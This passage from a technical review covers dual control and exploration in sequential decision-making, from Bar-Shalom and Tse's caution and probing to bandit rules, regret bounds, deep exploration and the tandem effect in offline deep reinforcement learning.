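Tse, who developed much of the theory with Yaakov Bar-Shalom, classified controllers by what they assume about future measurements. A feedback controller uses every measurement it has received but ignores future ones when planning, so its learning is "accidental". A closed-loop controller also uses a statistical description of its future measurements, so it can plan what to learn. (Most engineers use "feedback" and "closed-loop" as synonyms.) In the opening example, a feedback agent would value the untried option at 0.50 in every future period and never choose it.

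Certainty equivalence ignores uncertainty, but another standard feedback method, open-loop feedback control, accounts for it without acting to reduce it. It plans all the remaining inputs on the assumption that its current belief won't change, applies the first, and plans again after the next measurement.

### Caution and probing

Consider a controller with one decision left. The system's next value will be d + bu plus noise, where d is known, u is the input, and the controller's belief about the gain b has mean b̂ and variance σ². The controller wants the value near zero and the input small. Apart from a constant, its expected cost is

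½(d + b̂u)² + ½σ²u² + ½ru²,

where r is the penalty on inputs. The best input is u = −b̂d/(b̂² + σ² + r).

Certainty equivalence leaves out σ². With b̂ = −0.5, d = 3.5, r = 0.2 and σ² = 0.5, it sets the input to 3.9, while the best input is 1.8. This reduction, called caution, is worthwhile because a large input acting through an uncertain gain makes the outcome less certain, and the quadratic cost penalises that uncertainty.

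The last decision involves no probing, since no later decision could use the information. One period earlier, a larger input is useful because it would leave a smaller σ² for the final decision, but caution favors a smaller input.

*Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) splits the approximate cost of an input into three parts, J = J_D + J_C + J_P.

- J_D, the deterministic part, is the cost if the current estimates are right and there is no noise.
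- J_C, the caution part, comes from present uncertainty and future noise. The input can't remove these, but it changes how much they cost.
- J_P, the probing part, comes from the uncertainty that will remain when the controller makes its later decisions. Each variance has a weight that measures how much it will hurt, and this weight is approximately the value of information.

In one of their examples, J_D alone is smallest at an input of 2.53. As the input increases, J_C rises much faster than J_P falls, so the sum of the three is smallest at a lower input, 1.33. They found by simulation that the true optimum is 1.63. The split relies on a second-order approximation around a planned path, so it gives the optimum only roughly.

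Caution without probing can make a controller increasingly cautious. In *Perspectives on Stochastic Predictive Control with Autonomous Model Adaptation*, Heirung and Mesbah describe controllers whose uncertainty makes them use tiny inputs. These inputs produce so little information that the uncertainty grows and the inputs shrink further.

In some problems, a controller has no reason to probe. The best known is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem, which is linear-quadratic control with known parameters and Gaussian noise. The controller sees the state x only through noisy measurements. If the next state is ax + bu + v, where u is the input and v is noise, and the current estimate is x̂, the controller predicts ax̂ + bu. Its error is a(x − x̂) + v. The input cancels because the controller knows its effect exactly, so every input leaves the same uncertainty and J_P is constant. Certainty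 equivalence is then optimal. If the gain b is unknown, the error also contains (b − b̂)u, so the input affects the uncertainty.

*State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) points out that measurement noise that depends on the state can make probing useful again even without unknown parameters, since the controller can then move to where it measures better. In 1974 Bar-Shalom and Tse also argued the converse, that certainty equivalence is optimal only when inputs do not affect uncertainty. Derpich and Yüksel later found an error in that argument and gave a counterexample, as Wang and colleagues recount.

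### What early simulations found

Bar-Shalom and Tse tested their controller on a small problem where they could find the optimum by brute force. The state starts at zero and follows x(k + 1) = ax(k) + bu(k) + c + v(k) for two periods. Only the gain b is unknown. They simulated each first input 10,000 times, using the same random numbers for every first input, and followed it with the best possible second input. Their seven cases differ in the system's parameters, the noise and the penalties. The average costs were as follows.

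| Case | Certainty equivalence | Open-loop feedback | Probing controller | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 18.16 | 17.24 | 17.35 | 17.23 |
| II | 17.18 | 12.53 | 12.65 | 12.50 |
| III | 18.47 | 14.55 | 15.07 | 14.54 |
| IV | 24.10 | 24.10 | 18.70 | 17.60 |
| V | 2.114 | 1.889 | 1.933 | 1.881 |
| VI | 1.563 | 1.414 | 1.422 | 1.411 |
| VII | 0.656 | 0.633 | 0.681 | 0.605 |

In Case IV the controller's prior mean for the gain is zero, so the prior doesn't indicate whether a positive input will push the state up or down. The formula for the last decision gives a best final input of zero when b̂ = 0, however large σ² is. A controller that doesn't probe therefore applies nothing in either period, and the state drifts from 0 to about 3.5 and then to about 5.95. Bar-Shalom and Tse also tested two methods not in the table, by MacRae and by Chow, and these too gave zero input and a cost of 24.10.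 Chow's method is supposed to anticipate learning. It may have failed here because positive and negative inputs are equally good, which makes the cost curve flat at zero input.

In Case IV, probing with a first input u adds 0.35u² to the first period's cost. The optimal input of 1.67 adds about 1.0, but it cuts the variance of the gain from 0.5 to 0.06, and the better second decision lowers the second period's cost by about 7.5. Experimenting was worthwhile, but the probing controller's input of 2.40 was too large. It added about 2.0 to the first period's cost and cut the variance to 0.03, without lowering the second period's cost any further.

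In each of the other six cases, caution outweighed probing and open-loop feedback beat the probing controller. In Case VII, the probing controller did worse than certainty equivalence. Bar-Shalom and Tse attribute this mostly to the short horizon, where only one later decision can benefit from learning, and to accidental learning, since any nonzero first input gives some information about the gain. Most of the available improvement over certainty equivalence came from caution. In Case II, open-loop feedback eliminated all but 0.03 of certainty equivalence's loss of 4.68.

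Longer problems can make planned learning much more valuable. Tse simulated a system with three state variables and six unknown parameters over 20 steps. The loss was half the squared distance from a target at the end, plus a small penalty for inputs along the way. When only one state variable had to hit a target, the average loss over 20 runs was 114 for certainty equivalence, 14 for the dual controller and 6 for a controller that knew the parameters. The worst runs had losses of 458 with certainty equivalence and 53 with dual control. When all three variables had to hit a target, the averages were 104, 28 and 15. The dual controller had a larger input penalty before the last step than certainty equivalence did, 3.2 against 1.4 on the first task and 12 against 7 on the second. It also took 45 seconds of computing time per run, compared with 6 for certainty equivalence.

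These gaps are too large to be due to chance, even with 20 runs. But all the runs used the same true parameters, which lay between 1.3 and 2.8 standard deviations from the controller's starting estimates, so the test favoured whichever controller learned faster. Tse remarks that certainty equivalence did better on the harder task because the extra control effort happened to give it more information about the parameters. The plots of estimation error support that explanation, but the difference of 10 in average cost is well within the noise.

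In *First Order Dual Control*, Norman (1976) tested a simpler dual controller on a problem with ten periods, three unknown coefficients and a target for the last period. He varied the target to change how much the final decision mattered, and averaged the losses over 100 runs. With a target of 0, the dual controller's average loss was 10.5, slightly higher than the 9.7 of a cautious controller that didn't probe. With a target of 100, the average loss was 163 for the dual controller, 1,726 for certainty equivalence and 3,512 for the cautious controller.

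Norman also found a problem on which probing did harm. Over three sets of 100 runs, the average loss was 20.5 for the dual controller and 15.9 for the cautious one. In one run, the true gain was 1.0 but the initial estimate was 0.157. The dual controller applied an input of −8.1, which should have moved the system by about −1.3 according to the estimate but moved it by −8.1. Its loss on that run was 47.7, against 12.4 for the cautious controller. A calculated value of information depends on the same estimates that the experiment is meant to improve, so it can be least reliable when the agent knows least.

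### Newer exact results and approximations

Heirung, Paulson and colleagues (2018), in *Model Predictive Control with Active Learning under Model Uncertainty*, solved a small problem almost exactly to see when planning to learn improves control. The system is either stable and responds weakly to inputs, or unstable and responds strongly. Planning to learn didn't help when the controller already knew which model was true. It helped little when the state was near its target, because ordinary operation would identify the model anyway with little loss of performance. It helped a lot when the state was far from the target and the two models were about equally likely.

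Mathematicians have only recently treated some very simple problems exactly. *Optimal agnostic control of unknown linear dynamics in a bounded parameter range* (Carruth, Eggl and colleagues, 2025) studies a particle whose position q changes at the rate aq + u, plus noise, where the controller chooses u and only a is unknown. Two running totals contain all the information about a in the history, so the Bellman equation has four variables: position, time and the two totals. If the equation has a sufficiently smooth solution, the policy derived from it is optimal. Numerical results in the paper suggest that such a solution exists, but there is no proof. Under the same assumption, a controller that has no prior and wants to minimise its worst-case regret should act as if a could take only a finite set of values, chosen so that its regret is greatest at exactly those values.

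The problem is harder when the gain is unknown. Carruth and colleagues conjecture that no optimal policy exists even if the gain can only be 1 or −1. A pulse of size u lasting a time t incurs a penalty of u²t, and the information it gives about the gain is also proportional to u²t. A stronger, shorter pulse can therefore give the same information sooner for the same penalty, and any pulse can be replaced by a shorter one.

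*Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) gives an explicit policy for unknown gains in discrete time, where pulses can't be arbitrarily short. The policy protects against worst-case disturbances but requires the rest of the system to be known. It uses certainty equivalence when it has enough data and otherwise adds a random element to the input. In a simulated unstable system, the controller did nothing for three steps because the state was in a region where exploring was not worthwhile. It then randomised one input and quickly learned the gain.

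For problems with several unknowns and unlimited inputs, even the basic theory is incomplete. *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson, 2026) studies a substitute problem that replaces the Gaussian surprise in each measurement with one that takes countably many values. It proves that the Bellman equation for this substitute has a unique solution within a suitable class of functions and that standard algorithms converge to it. How far this solution differs from that of the original problem is still unknown.

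Practical methods are approximate, and many build on model predictive control, which plans a short sequence of inputs, applies the first and then plans again. Some approximate the Bellman equation. Others require the data to be informative or add a term that penalises uncertainty, and the strength of that requirement or penalty then has to be tuned. *Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control* (2026) starts from the expected squared distance between the system's output and the unknown best operating point. This equals the squared distance to the estimated best point plus the uncertainty about where the true one is, so minimising it encourages both exploitation and exploration.

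Heirung and Mesbah compared one approximation with a near-exact solution, again with two candidate models. The approximate controller favours inputs for which the models predict clearly different results. Its average cost was almost identical to that of the near-exact solution, and it ran several orders of magnitude faster. They had not yet tested it on a system of practical size.

Heirung and colleagues also simulated a chemical reactor in which the reaction constant suddenly falls by 10%. To protect product quality, the concentration must not fall more than 3% below its target. A controller that kept its old model let the concentration fall well below that limit. A second controller stopped normal control for a minute and a half to run an experiment. It estimated the new constant to within 2.4%, but by then the process had drifted and the controller couldn't fully bring it back. A passive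 learner re-estimated the constant from ordinary operating data, but so slowly that it also broke the limit. The active learner varied the flow by 1 cubic decimetre per minute, within an allowed range of 40 to 120, whenever its predictions were off by more than a set amount. Heirung and colleagues conclude that such probing can limit the loss of performance after a change like this. However, their controller used a fixed trigger and never calculated what each step was worth.

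## Choosing a rule for exploration

Designers can rarely calculate the exact value of each experiment, and the Gittins index is exact only for independent options, so most systems use a simpler rule.

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the main exploration rules behave differently. An agent has tried option 1 a thousand times with 600 successes, option 2 a thousand times with 400 successes, and option 3 only five times with 2 successes. Option 2 is almost certainly not the best, but option 3 might be. A greedy policy would keep choosing option 1 and would probably never learn whether option 3 is better.

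### Four standard rules

Epsilon-greedy usually takes the option with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it picks an option at random. It needs only a running average for each option and almost no computation. *Scalable and Interpretable Contextual Bandits* (2025), a literature review with a retail prototype, describes it as often effective when more complex rules are too hard to build and tune. Its weakness is that its random picks don't depend on how much the agent already knows, so in the example it tests option 2 as often as option 3.

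Upper confidence bound (UCB) rules are optimistic. They score each option by the highest average reward that is still plausible and take the option with the top score. For rewards between 0 and 1, the UCB1 version uses the score

x̄ + √(2 ln t / n),

where x̄ is the option's average reward so far, n is the number of times the agent has tried it, and t is the number of rounds so far. The rule needs no prior and is very fast. In the example, the scores are 0.72, 0.52 and 2.14, so the agent takes option 3. If option 3 went on succeeding 40% of the time, UCB1 would take it about 140 times in a row before returning to option 1. A success rate can't be 2.14, which shows how loose the bound is when there are few data.

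Optimistic rules can perform badly when the reward depends on many options at once. Russo and colleagues simulated a website that shows each visitor 100 of 1,000 items and gets a click if the visitor likes any of them. Over 20,000 rounds, UCB1 had an average regret of 1,223, while a greedy policy had 135. UCB1 scored each list as if every item on it had its highest plausible appeal. Shrinking UCB1's exploration bonus to a twentieth of its size cut the regret to 115.

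Thompson sampling, proposed by Thompson in 1933, draws a success rate for each option from the agent's current belief and takes the option with the highest draw. It therefore takes each option with the probability that the option is best, given the data. In the example, these probabilities are 82% for option 1, almost zero for option 2 and 18% for option 3. On the website problem, its regret was 72. But with only 50 items and lists of 10, a UCB rule tuned on the same simulation had a regret of 160, compared with 183 for Thompson sampling.

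Thompson sampling needs a prior and a way to draw from the updated belief. For a neural network, an exact draw is impractical. One substitute is to train several networks, each on data with different random noise added, and act on one picked at random. In a simulation by Russo and colleagues with 100 options, this method beat the best schedule they found for epsilon-greedy, and 30 networks were enough for it to perform very well. Thompson sampling does poorly when few decisions remain. A gambler with fewer plays left than slot machines should settle for the best machine found so far, but Thompson sampling would keep trying new ones.

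Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling*, proposed a rule that weighs the cost of each action against what it would teach. In each round, information-directed sampling chooses π, the probabilities of taking each option, to minimise

Δ(π)² / g(π).

Here Δ(π) is the expected regret in this round, and g(π) is the expected information gained about which option is best, measured as the expected fall in entropy. Entropy measures uncertainty and is zero when the agent is certain which option is best. The rule never needs to randomise between more than two options.

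An exploration rule sometimes needs to randomise. Suppose a known option succeeds half the time, and an unknown one succeeds either 75% or 25% of the time. Suppose also that the rule is deterministic and depends only on the current belief about the unknown option. If the rule takes the known option at some belief, that belief never changes, so it takes the known option forever. If it takes the unknown option at every belief, it keeps doing so even when that option is the worse one. Either way, there is a prior for which its regret grows in proportion to time.

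The knowledge gradient is a rule based on the earlier calculation of the value of one trial followed by a commitment. If the agent in the previous example gives the 75% rate a probability of 1/4 or less, one success could not change its choice, so the knowledge gradient never tries the unknown option, however many rounds remain.

Russo and Van Roy compared these rules on 2,000 simulated problems, each with ten options and 1,000 rounds. They drew the success rates uniformly between 0 and 1. The times below are in millionths of a second.

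| Rule | Average regret | Time per decision, 10 options | Time per decision, 70 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | 130.7 | 8 | 5 |
| Knowledge gradient | 51.0 | 36 | 17 |
| Thompson sampling | 28.1 | 25 | 28 |
| UCB with bounds from the Bayesian belief | 22.8 | 126 | 167 |
| Information-directed sampling | 18.0 | 11,013 | 185,560 |

The knowledge gradient's regret varied widely around its average, from below 0.7 in the best tenth of runs to above 159 in the worst tenth. Information-directed sampling had the lowest average regret, but it took hundreds to thousands of times as long per decision as Thompson sampling. A delay of a fifth of a second per decision is acceptable for a clinical trial but probably not for a busy website. Information-directed sampling also needs a full probability model, and its calculations can become impractical when there are very many options.

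### How much regret is unavoidable

In 1985 Lai and Robbins proved a lower bound on regret when the options are independent. It covers every rule that eventually does well whatever the success rates are. (Always taking option 1 costs nothing if option 1 is best, but that rule fails on other problems.) For large T, regret after T rounds must be at least about

ln T × Σ (θ* − θₐ) / KL(θₐ, θ*).

Here θ* is the best option's success rate, θₐ is a worse option's success rate, and the sum runs over all worse options. The divergence KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) measures how fast results from an option with rate p provide evidence against the rate q.

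For two options with success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the divergence is KL(0.5, 0.6) = 0.0204, so the bound is (0.1/0.0204) ln T ≈ 4.9 ln T. That is about 45 over 10,000 rounds and 68 over a million. The agent must take the worse option about 450 times in the first 10,000 rounds, but only about 230 more times in the next 990,000.

Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 acts at random in 10% of rounds and picks the worse option in half of those. Even after it has found the better option, it loses 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005 per round. That adds up to 50 over 10,000 rounds and 5,000 over a million.

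The bound is asymptotic, so the comparison between 50 and 45 is only a rough guide. With success rates of 0.51 and 0.50, for example, the bound's leading term at 10,000 rounds would be 460, although an agent that always took the worse option would lose only 100. The figure of 50 also leaves out early rounds in which the worse option looks better by chance. A rough calculation from the UCB1 formula, ignoring chance, gives a regret of about 88 over 10,000 rounds and 250 over a million. UCB1 therefore has no clear advantage over epsilon-greedy at 10,000 rounds, but loses about a twentieth as much over a million.

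Epsilon-greedy works better if ε falls over time, as in Robbins's schedule of increasingly rare tosses. Russo and colleagues simulated a shop choosing which of six products to offer. The best fixed ε was 0.07, but a schedule of ε = 9/(9 + t) did better, and Thompson sampling did better still.

The logarithmic bound describes how regret grows with the number of rounds for a fixed set of success rates. Other bounds cover the worst possible rates for a given number of rounds, including rates too close together to tell apart quickly. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) proves a worst-case bound of order √(NT ln T) for Thompson sampling with N options over T rounds.

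Regret can be lower when one option's reward is informative about another's. Russo and Van Roy prove that the expected regret of information-directed sampling is at most √(λHT), where H is the entropy of the initial belief about which option is best and λ is an upper bound on the ratio that the rule minimises. With K options whose rewards may be unrelated, λ is K/2. If reward is a linear function of d known features, λ is d/2. If the data are exogenous and reveal every option's reward, λ is 1/2 for any number of options. *Asymptotically Optimal Information-Directed Sampling* (2020) later developed a version for linear problems that also matches the asymptotic lower bound.

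In some control problems, an agent can reach nearly logarithmic regret without continuing to experiment. *Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that depend smoothly on unknown parameters. The controller explores for an initial phase and then acts on its current estimates. If data collected under the best policy would be enough to identify all the parameters, regret grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of episodes. Otherwise, the paper guarantees only that regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes. The condition generally fails in linear-quadratic control when the controller knows neither how the state evolves by itself nor how inputs affect the state.

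### When an inferior option is the best experiment

Optimistic rules and Thompson sampling choose only options that might be the best. This avoids wasting trials on hopeless options, but it can also rule out the most useful experiment.

Russo and Van Roy illustrate this with K options, exactly one of which pays 1 while the others pay nothing. Another option, numbered 0, pays 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the winning option. Option 0 never pays more than one half, so the agent knows it can't be the best. But its payment reveals the winner. For instance, a payment of 0.1 means the winner is option 5.

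Thompson sampling and an optimistic rule that knows how the payments work never take option 0. They try the other options one at a time, making 4.5 wrong choices on average with ten options and about 500 with a thousand. Information-directed sampling takes option 0 once and then always takes the winner, so its regret is below 1 for any number of options. With ten options, the ratio it minimizes is about 0.3 for option 0 and 2.5 for any of the others.

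In a less artificial case, a shop recommends several products at a time to a customer of unknown type. If the shop knew the type, it would fill the whole list with products for that type. Thompson sampling and optimistic rules therefore produce only lists aimed at a single type. A list of m products for m different types is never the best list once the shop knows the customer's type, but in the simplest version of the problem it lets the shop identify the type m times as fast.

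Seeking every kind of information can also lead to bad choices. Russo and Van Roy describe a shop that can list any number of products, so showing all of them is always best. A rule that rewards any information about the customer's tastes would still hide the favourite product to find out which one comes second, but information-directed sampling wouldn't.

### Rewards that need a long run of actions

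So far each action has brought its own result. In a long task, many actions may pass before anything informative happens.

*Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference* (Ortega and Braun, 2013) describes two possible environments. In one, the agent gets a reward only after taking action A k times in a row, and any B action sends it back to the start. In the other, A and B swap roles. The agent sees only rewards and initially gives each environment a probability of one half.

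Suppose the agent uses Thompson sampling and draws a new belief at every step. Until it completes a run of k identical actions, nothing it sees changes the probabilities, so each action is effectively a coin toss. A run of k takes about 2ᵏ tosses on average, or roughly a thousand actions for k = 10 and a million for k = 20. If the agent instead draws one belief and acts on it for k steps, it either gets the reward or learns that it is in the other environment, so it knows what to do after 10 or 20 actions.

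Russo and colleagues describe a similar problem in which the agent starts in the middle of a chain of positions and a reward lies N steps away at one end, but the agent doesn't know which. With an accurate prior, an agent that draws a belief once per episode learns where the reward is in a single episode, while one that draws a new belief at every step needs at least 2ᴺ episodes on average. Drawing once per episode also takes less computation, because the agent plans only once per episode.

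Another step-by-step rule would not fix this. In Ortega and Braun's problem, the first action brings neither reward nor information, so a rule that considers only the next observation assigns no value to either A or B. The first action is useful only as part of a plan that includes the next k − 1 actions. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) calls this deep exploration. An agent may accept losses over many steps to reach an informative observation. The paper proposes drawing a random but plausible value function, which estimates the total future reward from each state and action. Uncertainty about a distant state then affects the estimated value of the actions that lead there.

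Committing to one drawn belief for a whole episode works only if the episode is long enough. Ortega and Braun note that if the run of steps needed to reach the reward keeps growing, an agent that redraws its belief at every step may never find the reward.

### Finding the best option for later use

Regret is the right measure when the outcome of every trial matters, as when a lender makes real loans. An engineer who tests vehicle designs in a simulator may care only about the final design, and should then experiment differently.

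With success rates of 0.6 and 0.5 again and 10,000 trials, a low-regret rule near the Lai and Robbins bound would try the worse option about 450 times. It would produce about 45 fewer successes than always choosing the better option, and its estimate of the difference would have a standard error of about 0.024. Splitting the trials evenly would cut the standard error to 0.010 but lose 500 successes. The even split is better if the trials are only simulated and the final choice will affect millions of people.

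Russo and Van Roy prove that the expected shortfall of the option that looks best at the end is no larger than the rule's average regret per round, so a low-regret rule still offers some protection for the final choice. When only the final choice counts, they suggest always taking the action that gives the most information about which option is best. The upper bound on the expected shortfall then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of trials.

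### Environments that drift

Thompson sampling explores less as its posterior narrows. If success rates change over time, the posterior can concentrate on rates that are out of date. A fixed ε wastes trials when success rates are stable, but it keeps every option under test.

Russo and colleagues suggest making the agent forget, either by using only its most recent observations or by discounting old ones a little each round. In their simulation, the agent moved its counts of successes and failures 1% of the way back to the prior each round. This limited its confidence about any option to what about 100 observations would justify, and evidence about an option it had stopped trying lost half its weight in 69 rounds. Ordinary Thompson sampling got worse as the success rates drifted, while the version that forgets kept performing reasonably well. Its regret per round didn't shrink to zero, but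 no rule can achieve that when the best option keeps changing.

Faster drift can make exploration less useful, because the rates may change before the agent can use what it has learned. A greedier policy may then do better.

### Large neural networks and rare rewards

Random exploration, or even none, can be enough for a neural network that gets frequent feedback. *NFQ2.0* (2025) trained controllers to balance a pole on a moving cart, using a reward designed to guide learning. Setting ε to zero made learning no slower and produced the most stable controllers. One of them had a maximum error of 0.8 degrees on the study's stability measure. This result comes from one task with a helpful reward, so it gives no reason to expect the same when rewards are rare.

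When rewards are rare, a common remedy is to pay the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bonuses based on visit counts as an extension of the UCB idea. Because later bonuses raise the value of earlier actions, they can encourage exploration over many steps. Recent work has found several problems with them:

- They change the goal. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) points out that two current bonuses for novelty within an episode carry no guarantee of leaving the best policy unchanged.
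- They can reward noise. According to *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), some of these bonuses are high for random or uninformative states early in training, which wastes many samples. Its own method rewards progress in learning instead, and steadily reached new states in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very rare rewards.
- They often come too late. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that existing methods lack optimism about states that the agent hasn't yet visited. It proposes a bonus based on the errors of several networks, which can be high before the first visit.

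A more principled approach is to estimate how uncertain the network is about long-term reward. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) investigates why this approach has worked inconsistently. The approach adds a fixed random function to a network's output and trains the network to cancel it wherever there are data. Any part that remains indicates uncertainty.

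They found three faults. With the usual random functions, the uncertainty vanished between clusters of data, where it should have been high. The standard way of training value functions also let the random function add noise to the reward signal. Finally, the goal of exploration changes as the agent learns, and the networks gradually lost the ability to adapt to it. In a simulated maze, more of their neurons became inactive over time until exploration stalled.

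Diaz-Bone and colleagues chose a random function that preserves uncertainty between data points, trained the reward and uncertainty estimates separately, and regularly moved some weights partway back to random values. Their algorithm reached new states more effectively and earned more reward than strong competitors on a range of simulated tasks. They also observe that most practical systems still explore by adding independent random changes to each action, which can take exponentially long when reaching a reward takes a long sequence of actions.

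Some new methods keep random exploration but control when or where the agent uses it. *Can Jev be Your Q or Policy in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses a separate model to decide at each step whether to explore, but the exploratory action is still uniformly random.

*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) goes further and removes learning from the exploration phase. The program runs many copies of a game at once, each taking random actions for a few steps at a time. When a copy fails, the program restarts it from the surviving copy with the highest score, breaking ties in favour of the least familiar state. If all the copies fail, the program returns them to earlier states and tries again. Once the search has found successful paths, a second phase trains a policy on them, starting near the end of each path and working backwards.

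This search found high-reward paths with about a tenth of the interactions that novelty-bonus methods needed. The trained policies set records on *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall!* and *Venture* among methods without game-specific knowledge. The approach also solved simulated robot-hand tasks from images, despite rare rewards and without human demonstrations. Mhammedi and Cohan argue that novelty bonuses are inefficient because the agent must keep retraining its policy as exploration changes the reward.

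The problem of k identical actions helps explain why restarting makes random actions so much more effective. An agent returned to its last correct position after each mistake would need only about two random tries per step, or about 2k actions in total instead of about 2ᵏ. But the search requires a simulator that can return to a saved state. A lender can't take back a loan to see what would have happened under a different decision, and a physical robot usually can't return exactly to where it was before it fell.

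## Training on data that another agent collected

Offline learning seems to avoid the drawbacks that come with every exploration rule. Long before computer scientists, psychologists asked whether studying another agent's data works as well as acting.

### The kitten carousel

For *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963), Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and then put them in pairs into a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten in each pair walked freely, and a linkage used its movements to carry the other around, so both saw much the same things. Held and Hein then placed each kitten at a "visual cliff", an apparent drop with a shallow side and a deep side. Only the kittens that had walked told the two sides apart.

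*Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes a follow-up that used each kitten as its own comparison. One eye received light while the kitten walked, and the other while it rode. The kitten later passed the cliff test with the eye it had used while walking and failed with the other, so riding had not simply made it reluctant to respond.

Other laboratories had trouble repeating the original result. One group suspected that the riders had paid less attention to their surroundings, so it gave some kittens toy cars to watch and let others operate a go-cart by lifting their heads. None of these kittens could walk, but they judged depth correctly, while kittens with similar exposure to light but nothing to hold their attention did not. Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020), in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, reply that these kittens were not entirely passive, because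 they could still move their eyes and heads. They also mention a different objection, that a rider may have seen perfectly well but never had the chance to connect what it saw with commands to its legs.

Their own experiment controlled for more of this. In 35 pairs of people, each person held a sensor attached to the same sliding bar and judged from its vibrations which of two objects was wider. Both people's hands made the same movement and felt the same vibration, but only one person controlled the bar. Froese and Ortiz-Garin found no evidence that controlling the bar mattered, though several participants said they had used strategies that did not rely on perceiving space.

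The carousel therefore varied at least three things at once: control over the data, attention, and knowledge of the motor commands. Machine learning can separate them. *Embodied AI in Machine Learning* (2025) points out that a robot dataset can include the motor signals that the riding kitten lacked, and a program that processes every record does not miss any through inattention.

### Two networks, one stream of data

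Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney built a software version of the carousel in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Two networks with the same design learn to play Atari games. Each network estimates an action's Q-value, which is the total future reward that will follow from taking that action in a given state, and uses an epsilon-greedy policy.

One network, the player, generates all the training data. The other, the observer, trains on the same batches of the player's experience, in the same order and with the same learning rule. The two differ only in their random starting weights. The player takes 200 million steps, and after every million the experimenters test both networks by letting each play on its own. Neither network learns from these tests.

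The observer generally failed, even though the player learned from the same data. Fujimoto and others noticed this in 2019, and Ostrovski and colleagues confirmed it on 57 games and named it the tandem effect. After 100 million steps, the two networks gave their highest values to different actions in more than 75% of states, averaged over the games. Their values were similar for the actions that the player usually took but differed more for the rest. In about 12 of the games, the observer greatly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew during training.

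### What causes the gap

Ostrovski and colleagues tested three explanations, mostly on four of the games.

One is bootstrapping, which means learning from one's own estimates. The network moves its estimate for an action towards the target

r + γ·Q̄(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action that the network rates highest there, and Q̄ is the estimate from a slightly older copy of the network. If Q̄ is too high in one state, the error spreads to the states that lead to it. To test this, the experimenters gave the observer the player's targets. Both networks then received identical inputs and identical targets. The observer's overestimates disappeared, but the gap shrank only a little, and the observer still failed in all but the easiest games. Bootstrapping makes the errors larger without being their source.

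Another explanation is that the player's data leave too much out. The experimenters copied a trained agent, then had the original stop learning but keep playing while the copy trained on its games. Although the copy began as a good player and its data came from a policy identical to the one it started with, it quickly got worse in all but the easiest games. It also got worse when it only had to estimate how well the original's policy would do, and even when it was fitted to the total rewards the original went on to collect. In these runs, the copy's estimates were accurate for actions that were common in the data and poor for rare ones.

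The gap became much smaller when 10% to 20% of the observer's training data came from its own games, and it disappeared at 50%.

The third explanation is about how a network generalises from actions in its training data to other actions. The remaining tests concern both this generalisation and the data.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The player makes random moves more often | The observer gets closer to the player's score |
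| The game sometimes ignores the chosen action and repeats the previous one | No substantial change |
| The observer trains on a larger stock of the player's past data | The failure mostly comes later |
| The observer makes more updates on the same data | The observer does worse |
| Both networks are wider (small control tasks) | The gap narrows |
| Both networks have more layers (small control tasks) | The gap widens |
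| The observer uses the player's layers and trains only the last one itself | The observer matches the player |

The two kinds of randomness had different effects because the player's random moves add records of actions it would not otherwise have chosen, while repeating the previous action adds few such records. Extra updates made the observer play worse, so slow learning alone cannot explain its poor results. The observer played better when it had less freedom to generalise in its own way.

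### Why the errors survive

A learner makes an extrapolation error when it misjudges a state or action that its data hardly cover. Suppose a state offers five actions. The best is worth 10, and the data include so many trials of it that the learner knows this value almost exactly. The other four are each worth 8, but they appear so rarely that the learner's estimates of them have a standard error of 2. If these errors are independent and normally distributed, the learner will overrate at least one of the four enough to rank it above the best action in about half of such states. A policy that takes the highest estimate will choose a worse action in those states.

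A player that overestimated an action would try it and correct the estimate. The observer learns only from the player's data, which contains few trials of that action because the player doesn't share the observer's mistake. More data of the same kind won't help much, since most of it will be trials of the action the observer already understands. Once the observer acts on its own, each wrong action can also lead it to states that the data covers less well, where its estimates are even worse.

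Coverage therefore depends on both the data and the learner. The player's data covered the player's policy well but the observer's policy badly, even though the two networks had the same design and training.

Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed dataset unless something else restrains it, but their experiments don't establish a claim that broad. Agarwal and others got strong offline results in 2020 using the entire record of an agent's training, 200 million steps, whereas the observer in Ostrovski and colleagues' experiments normally drew on only the latest million. A learner that keeps a separate entry for every state and action can also avoid extrapolation if it has enough data on each.

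### World models trained offline

Learning how the environment works, instead of what each action is worth, might avoid the problem, because the environment works the same way whichever agent is acting. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* tested this on 31 simulated tasks, including locomotion, handling objects and small games. It used DreamerV3, which learns a world model that predicts the next state and reward, and trains its policy entirely on the model's predictions. One agent acted and trained on the data it collected. A second trained on the same batches in the same order, as in the tandem experiments, and a third had the first agent's complete record from the start.

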